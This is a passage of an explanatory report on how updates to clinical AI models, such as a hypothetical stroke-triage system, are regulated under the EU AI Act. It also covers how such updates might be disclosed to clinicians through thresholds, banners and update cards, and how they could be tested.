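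A high-risk system needs a new assessment if its maker makes a "substantial modification" to it. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. Those requirements cover matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the maker planned and documented them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The table applies these rules to a stroke model.

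| Change to a stroke model | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The maker extends it from adults to children | Yes, because its purpose has changed |
| The maker retrains it within limits that the original assessment covered | No |
| The maker retrains it in a way nobody had planned, and its accuracy changes materially | Yes, if this affects compliance |
| The maker upgrades a software library that the model depends on | Only if the upgrade was unplanned and affects compliance |

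Medical devices also come under separate EU device law. According to EU guidance reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, changes planned and assessed at the start don't count as changes to the certified device under that law either. For other changes, makers have to apply two tests, one under each law. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* explains that "substantial modification" is a concept only in the AI Act and doesn't automatically match a significant change under device law.

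None of these high-risk rules applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, noted in June in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidance for makers on what counts as a substantial change.

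Some products may never come under the rules. If a maker puts a high-risk system on the market before August 2028, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, and the provision doesn't define "significantly". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, and these may include some products used in public hospitals. But a maker could sell a model in July 2028, release small updates for years and stay outside the high-risk rules, while users had to learn what each update did.

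The Act will require makers to give instructions and other information to deployers, the organisations that use a system (here, usually hospitals). Ferrario and Hatherley argue that this doesn't settle how to explain a permitted change to the different people who work with the system. Hospitals already have a duty concerning staff training. Until July, they had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but since then they have only had to take measures to support that understanding. A course given when a hospital starts using a tool could count as such a measure, but it can't cover versions that don't exist yet.

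### A limit that triggers a notice

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a three-step method for updates that the rules permit but that clinicians need to know about. They reject disclosing every change, because clinicians would stop reading the notices. They also reject disclosing nothing or stopping updates altogether.

The maker first defines which changes are acceptable. A change outside these limits leads to a new assessment, a return to the previous version or some other intervention. Changes within the limits are called "tolerable", and the rest of the method deals with these.

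The maker then chooses a set of measurements that together describe whether the system is working properly. Accuracy would normally be one, and others might cover security, the quality of incoming data or how well human oversight works. At any time *t* the results form a list of numbers, m(t) = (m₁(t), …, mₙ(t)), which Ferrario and Hatherley call the system's trustworthiness profile. A function L converts the list into one of a few levels:

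T(t) = L(m(t))

In their simplest example, accuracy is the only measurement, and the boundaries between the three levels are at 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.95 to 0.92 leaves the system at the top level, while a fall to 0.89 moves it to the middle level. They prefer steps to a sliding scale because they don't want every small fluctuation to prompt a reassessment. Steps only partly prevent this, since a system whose accuracy hovers between 0.899 and 0.901 would keep changing level.

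The last step covers updates that leave the system at the same level. The maker measures how far the new profile is from the profile at the time of installation, t₀, and discloses the update if the distance Δ exceeds a limit ε:

if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, disclose the update

The simplest distance adds up the differences between the two lists, ignoring plus and minus signs. As an invented example, suppose the top level requires at least 85% correct advice overall and 80% for patients over 75, and the limit ε is 0.10.

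| Measurement | At installation | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, all patients | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Correct advice, patients over 75 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Patients over 75 advised to transfer | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Distance from installation | – | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Notice to clinicians | – | No | Yes | No |

All three versions stay at the top level. Version B triggers a notice because its distance is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.15, mostly from the extra transfers. If the maker had measured only overall accuracy, the distance would have been 0.01 and clinicians would have received no notice. The method can therefore detect a change for older patients only if someone thought beforehand to measure them separately.

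Version C triggers no notice because it is almost identical to the system at installation. But clinicians have spent months with version B, so they see transfers suddenly drop from 41% to 31% of older patients. The distance between B and C is 0.14, which is over the limit. If C were instead the same as B, the rule would trigger a second notice although nothing had changed. Makers could avoid both problems by measuring the distance from the last version that clinicians were told about. Slow drift would still add up and eventually trigger a notice.

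Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. In the Norwegian mammography comparison, the distance for interval cancers would have been only 0.005, although nearly a quarter of them had gained or lost a top score. To detect such changes, the profile would need a measurement that compares the two versions case by case, such as a compatibility score or the share of patients whose output changed.

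Choosing the limit is a matter of judgement, and so is adding a change in accuracy to a change in the number of transfers with equal weight. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can determine the right measurements or limits, and they want makers to document their reasons. They also allow makers to give a decline more weight than an improvement. That makes sense for patient safety, but an improvement can also mislead clinicians, as with the nurse who keeps dismissing alerts after they have become more accurate.

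### The stroke-triage case

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the method with a hypothetical system for emergency stroke care. It uses brain scans, the patient's age, the time since symptoms began and a stroke severity score. It recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a comprehensive stroke centre, or monitoring them and reassessing later. The doctors have no time to investigate how it works, so they rely on what they have learned from using it.

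After eight months, the hospitals' CT scanners get a software upgrade that slightly changes the images. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its threshold. Overall performance improves a little, and the system stays at the top level. But recent cases dominate the new training data, so the model now weights perfusion maps (images of blood flow in the brain) differently. It recommends transfer more often for some older patients with moderately severe strokes. Its advice also flips more often for patients on the borderline between on-site treatment and transfer.

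In the story, experienced staff notice almost at once that the pattern of overnight alerts has changed. This may be optimistic, since only six of the 48 participants in the heart-sound experiment reported a much worse decline without being prompted. Even a doctor who notices more alerts at night doesn't know that the advice for older patients has changed.

If the distance exceeds the limit, a short banner appears on the triage screen with the date of the update and the message "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." Doctors can tap it for a summary of which recommendations changed, for which patients, in which direction, and how this is likely to affect their work. Hospital managers and auditors get a fuller record with the test results.

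The banner identifies the affected patients, unlike a generic notice about improved performance. But "may differ" doesn't show whether the model now advises transfer more or less often, and a doctor treating a stroke patient may not tap for more. With the invented figures for version B, the banner could instead read, "Now advises transfer for 41% of patients over 75 (previously 30%)." This would take no longer to read. The doctor would still need to know whether the extra transfers were right, and in the invented example, advice for this group had become slightly less accurate. Including this would make the banner more useful, although a maker might be reluctant to display it.

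### Who answers for a missed notice

Ferrario and Hatherley then imagine a case without such a notice. Four days after the update, a registrar who doesn't know about it keeps an older patient under observation when the patient should have gone to the stroke centre, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the system, but neither can show that the registrar knew how the system's behaviour had changed.

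They propose a documented chain of notices. The provider discloses the change, the hospital acknowledges it, and the system's users get a version of the notice suited to their jobs. If the provider decides that an update is too small to disclose, it is responsible for that decision, which reviewers can examine later. Presumably, the provider would also be responsible for failing to send a notice that its own rule required, and a hospital would be responsible for failing to pass on a notice it received. Courts may divide legal liability differently from how this proposal assigns responsibility.

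Responsibility is less clear if the registrar saw the banner and tapped "OK". People often dismiss a message to get to the screen behind it, so a record of the tap proves only that the banner appeared. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore assume too much when they hold that, once someone has acknowledged a disclosure, later decisions take place "under conditions of appropriate reliance". If the hospital treats the tap as proof of understanding, responsibility falls on the person who had the least time and information. Acknowledgement by a department head with time to read the summary and brief the staff would be better evidence that the information had reached them.

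The harm in the story also doesn't match the update's main change, which made transfer recommendations more common for some older patients. This patient suffered because nobody transferred them. An update can increase transfer recommendations for some patients and reduce them for others, but a registrar who had learned only that transfers were up might have expected unnecessary transfers rather than missed ones. So even a prompt, well-worded notice might not have prevented the harm.

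### What other remedies would tell the same doctor

Hatherley assesses several other remedies, some for opaque models in general and others specifically for updates. The table shows how these remedies, and the federated learning that he and Sparrow discuss, would apply to the stroke system.

| Remedy | What the stroke doctor would learn |
|---|---|
| Explanation of the current output | The perfusion map counted heavily for this patient |
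| Explanation comparing two versions | The old version would have advised treatment on site, and the perfusion map accounts for most of the difference |
| Update card | Transfer advice has become more common for patients over 75 |
| Validation | The new version is slightly more accurate overall |
| Interpretable model | The exact rule for transfer, before and after the update |
| Federated learning | The same inputs should get the same advice at the other hospital |

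Explanations of the current output usually come from a second program, which varies the inputs and measures how the output changes. On a scan, it might highlight the area that affected the output most. These explanations are approximations. Hatherley cites an experiment in which such methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Other studies he cites found that explanations made users overconfident, and that people sometimes did worse with the model and its explanations than with the model alone. The explanations also describe only the present version of the model, so the doctor learns that the perfusion map mattered, but not that it matters more than it did last month.

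Hatherley would therefore like researchers to develop "bi-factual" explanations, which explain why one thing happened in one case and something else in a similar one. The more familiar counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if the facts had been different, for example that the system would have advised monitoring if this patient's symptoms had begun two hours earlier. A bi-factual explanation would instead cover why the system recommends transfer today when its previous version recommended treating a similar patient on site. An update raises this question for the doctor, but Hatherley notes that little research has addressed it. Bi-factual explanations would also be approximations, with the same risk of false reassurance, and would give a busy doctor more to read.

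A hospital could get part of the benefit by running both versions and showing a message only when their advice differs. If the versions disagreed about 4% of patients, a doctor who sees ten stroke patients a week would get a message about once every two and a half weeks. The hospital would have to pay to keep the old version running. In the stroke case, the old version would also be reading images from upgraded scanners that it wasn't trained for, so some disagreements would occur because it had become less accurate.

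Update cards are short documents that accompany each release. Hatherley suggests they could include new performance figures, changes in the training data, and changes in the model's limitations, biases and error boundary. They could also state whether the model has become more or less likely to diagnose a condition. A card for the Norwegian mammography update, for example, could have warned radiologists that the new version no longer flagged more than a quarter of the interval cancers the old version had flagged.

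Cards are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and Hatherley reports that developers often neglect to revise their documentation when a model changes. He also points out that cards describe the model in general rather than explain particular outputs, and that nobody could keep them current for a model that changes every other day. These objections are weaker for a model updated yearly. A card naming two or three kinds of patient to watch would take a minute to read, and a clinician could be more careful with those patients without knowing the reason for the change.

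Validating a new version before clinicians use it protects patients from a bad release but doesn't correct what clinicians believe about the model's errors. Compatible retraining would give clinicians less to relearn. But developers can measure compatibility only where there is an agreed right answer, and Hatherley notes that medicine has no universally accepted definition or test for sepsis.

Clinicians can follow how an interpretable model turns inputs into an output, so they can also compare two versions directly. For example, a points system might recommend transfer at 6 points and give 2 points for being over 75. If an update raises the points for age to 3, the advice changes only for patients over 75 whose other findings add up to exactly 3 points. Any doctor can work this out in her head, as long as she is told that the rule has changed.

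Hatherley concludes that interpretable models may often be the best choice in high-stakes settings until better remedies exist. He argues that they often perform as well as opaque models, despite the usual objection that they are less accurate, and that a slightly less accurate model could lead to better decisions if clinicians use it better. He accepts that only evidence can settle this. The case is strongest for risk scores based on a few dozen items from a patient's record. It is weaker for scans, where a model processes millions of pixels and a rule simple enough to follow may miss too much. Even a decision tree, a standard example of an interpretable model, becomes opaque if it grows large enough.

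Federated learning, in which copies of a model train jointly, addresses differences between hospitals but not changes over time. A doctor who moves between two sites would have one set of habits to learn instead of two, but each joint update would make those habits out of date at both sites. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that, besides paying for equipment, hospitals may have to process their data before sharing what a model has learned from it, and that different processing at each site can make the copies differ again. Implanted devices would have to send and receive updates, which would put patients' privacy at risk and give hackers a way in. Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that in an important set of cases, the choice will be between accepting variation and not using an adaptive model.

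### How many notices clinicians can absorb

Most of these remedies give clinicians more to read, and Hatherley warns that this could do more harm than good. The risk depends largely on how often models change. If a doctor uses six models, each updated four times a year, and is notified of every update, she would get 24 notices a year, which seems manageable. If each model changed weekly, she would get 312 and would probably soon start ignoring them, like other alerts that are usually irrelevant.

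A limit like Ferrario and Hatherley's could reduce the 312 to a handful, but it would have to let the right ones through. They also recommend different information for different people. Clinicians would get a sentence or two when they make the decision, managers a structured summary, and auditors the full documentation. Somebody at the hospital then has to read the longer versions and decide what to do about them, so some of the interpretive work moves from the bedside to an office. This helps clinicians if the office has staff to do it, but a small hospital may have nobody to spare.

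### Testing and releasing new versions

Hospitals can learn about a new version before it affects patients by running a silent trial, in which the model processes real cases but clinicians don't see the results. The London mammography study and the test of a sepsis model at Mass General Brigham were both silent trials. For an update, the most useful result would be a list of patients for whom the old and new versions disagreed, since staff could look for a pattern and warn their colleagues. The four health systems that kept Epic's old sepsis model running in the background already have the scores to make such a list.

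Moscow's health service has published an unusually detailed account of its testing. Since 2020 it has tried out 52 AI models on nearly 14 million imaging studies. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes the stages that the breast-screening application Celsus went through:

1. A radiologist checked its basic functions on four examinations.
2. Testers ran it on 100 examinations with known answers. To pass, it needed an area under the curve of at least 0.81, roughly the lower end of what radiologists achieve. If a model failed, the testers recommended that the developer update it and try again.
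3. Once it was in use at 112 medical facilities, staff counted technical defects every month. These were cases with no output, or in which the application had analysed only some of the four images in a mammogram. If more than 10% of cases were defective, they advised the developer to investigate and update it.
4. An expert reviewed a random sample of its outputs every month, 20 at first and later 80.

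The average share of technical defects fell from 9% to 1%. This matters to radiologists because a result of "nothing found" means much less if the application analysed only two of four images.

The pass mark is the same for every version, however good the previous one was. Version 0.18 passed easily, although it missed more of the abnormal examinations than version 0.17. A radiologist who knew only that it had passed would have had no reason to suspect this, but the testers had both results and could have told her.

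The monthly review is also too small to reliably detect uncommon problems. In 2022 the application received about 35,000 examinations a month, and the expert reviewed 80. If an update introduced a new kind of error in 1% of examinations, it would affect about 350 a month, but the expert's sample would have a 45% chance of including none of them.

When staff find a problem through monitoring, they may return to the previous version. Ferrario and Hatherley describe this as a standard option in machine learning operations, the engineering discipline of releasing and maintaining models. Engineers keep records of each version, compare incoming data with the training data, and retrain, roll back or withdraw a model when the two differ too much. A local committee can also make such decisions. The University of Michigan's committee had the sepsis alerts there switched off in 2020.

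Rolling a model back is another update for clinicians. Those who have adapted to the new version have to readapt, and those who joined in the meantime have never used the old one. In the stroke case, rolling back wouldn't restore the old behaviour, because the scanners would still be producing the new kind of image. A rollback therefore needs a notice as much as the original update did.

### Testing whether notices help

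Ferrario and Hatherley haven't tested their banner on clinicians, and they leave the question of how different notices affect people's use of a system to future research. The nearest evidence is discouraging. Educational sessions didn't prevent misunderstandings about the TREWS sepsis system, and telling users of the Civil War photograph website which model was new didn't prevent misunderstandings either. But neither group had received a short, specific warning about the cases where the new system behaved differently, which the banner is meant to provide.

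Researchers could test the banner with a simulated update. Clinicians would work through enough cases to become familiar with a model, and the researchers would then replace it with a version that is better overall but worse for patients over 75. One group would get no notice, another would learn only that the model had changed, and a third would see the banner. If the banner works, the third group should make fewer mistakes with patients over 75 than the other two groups.

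The researchers should also count mistakes with younger patients, because a warning about one group could make clinicians distrust the model's advice for everyone. Suppose that, in every 100 patients, the banner prevents two errors among the 40 who are over 75 but leads doctors to reject good advice for three of the other 60. Patients as a whole would be better off without the banner. The general notice could do even more damage, because it gives clinicians a reason to doubt the model without indicating which advice to doubt.
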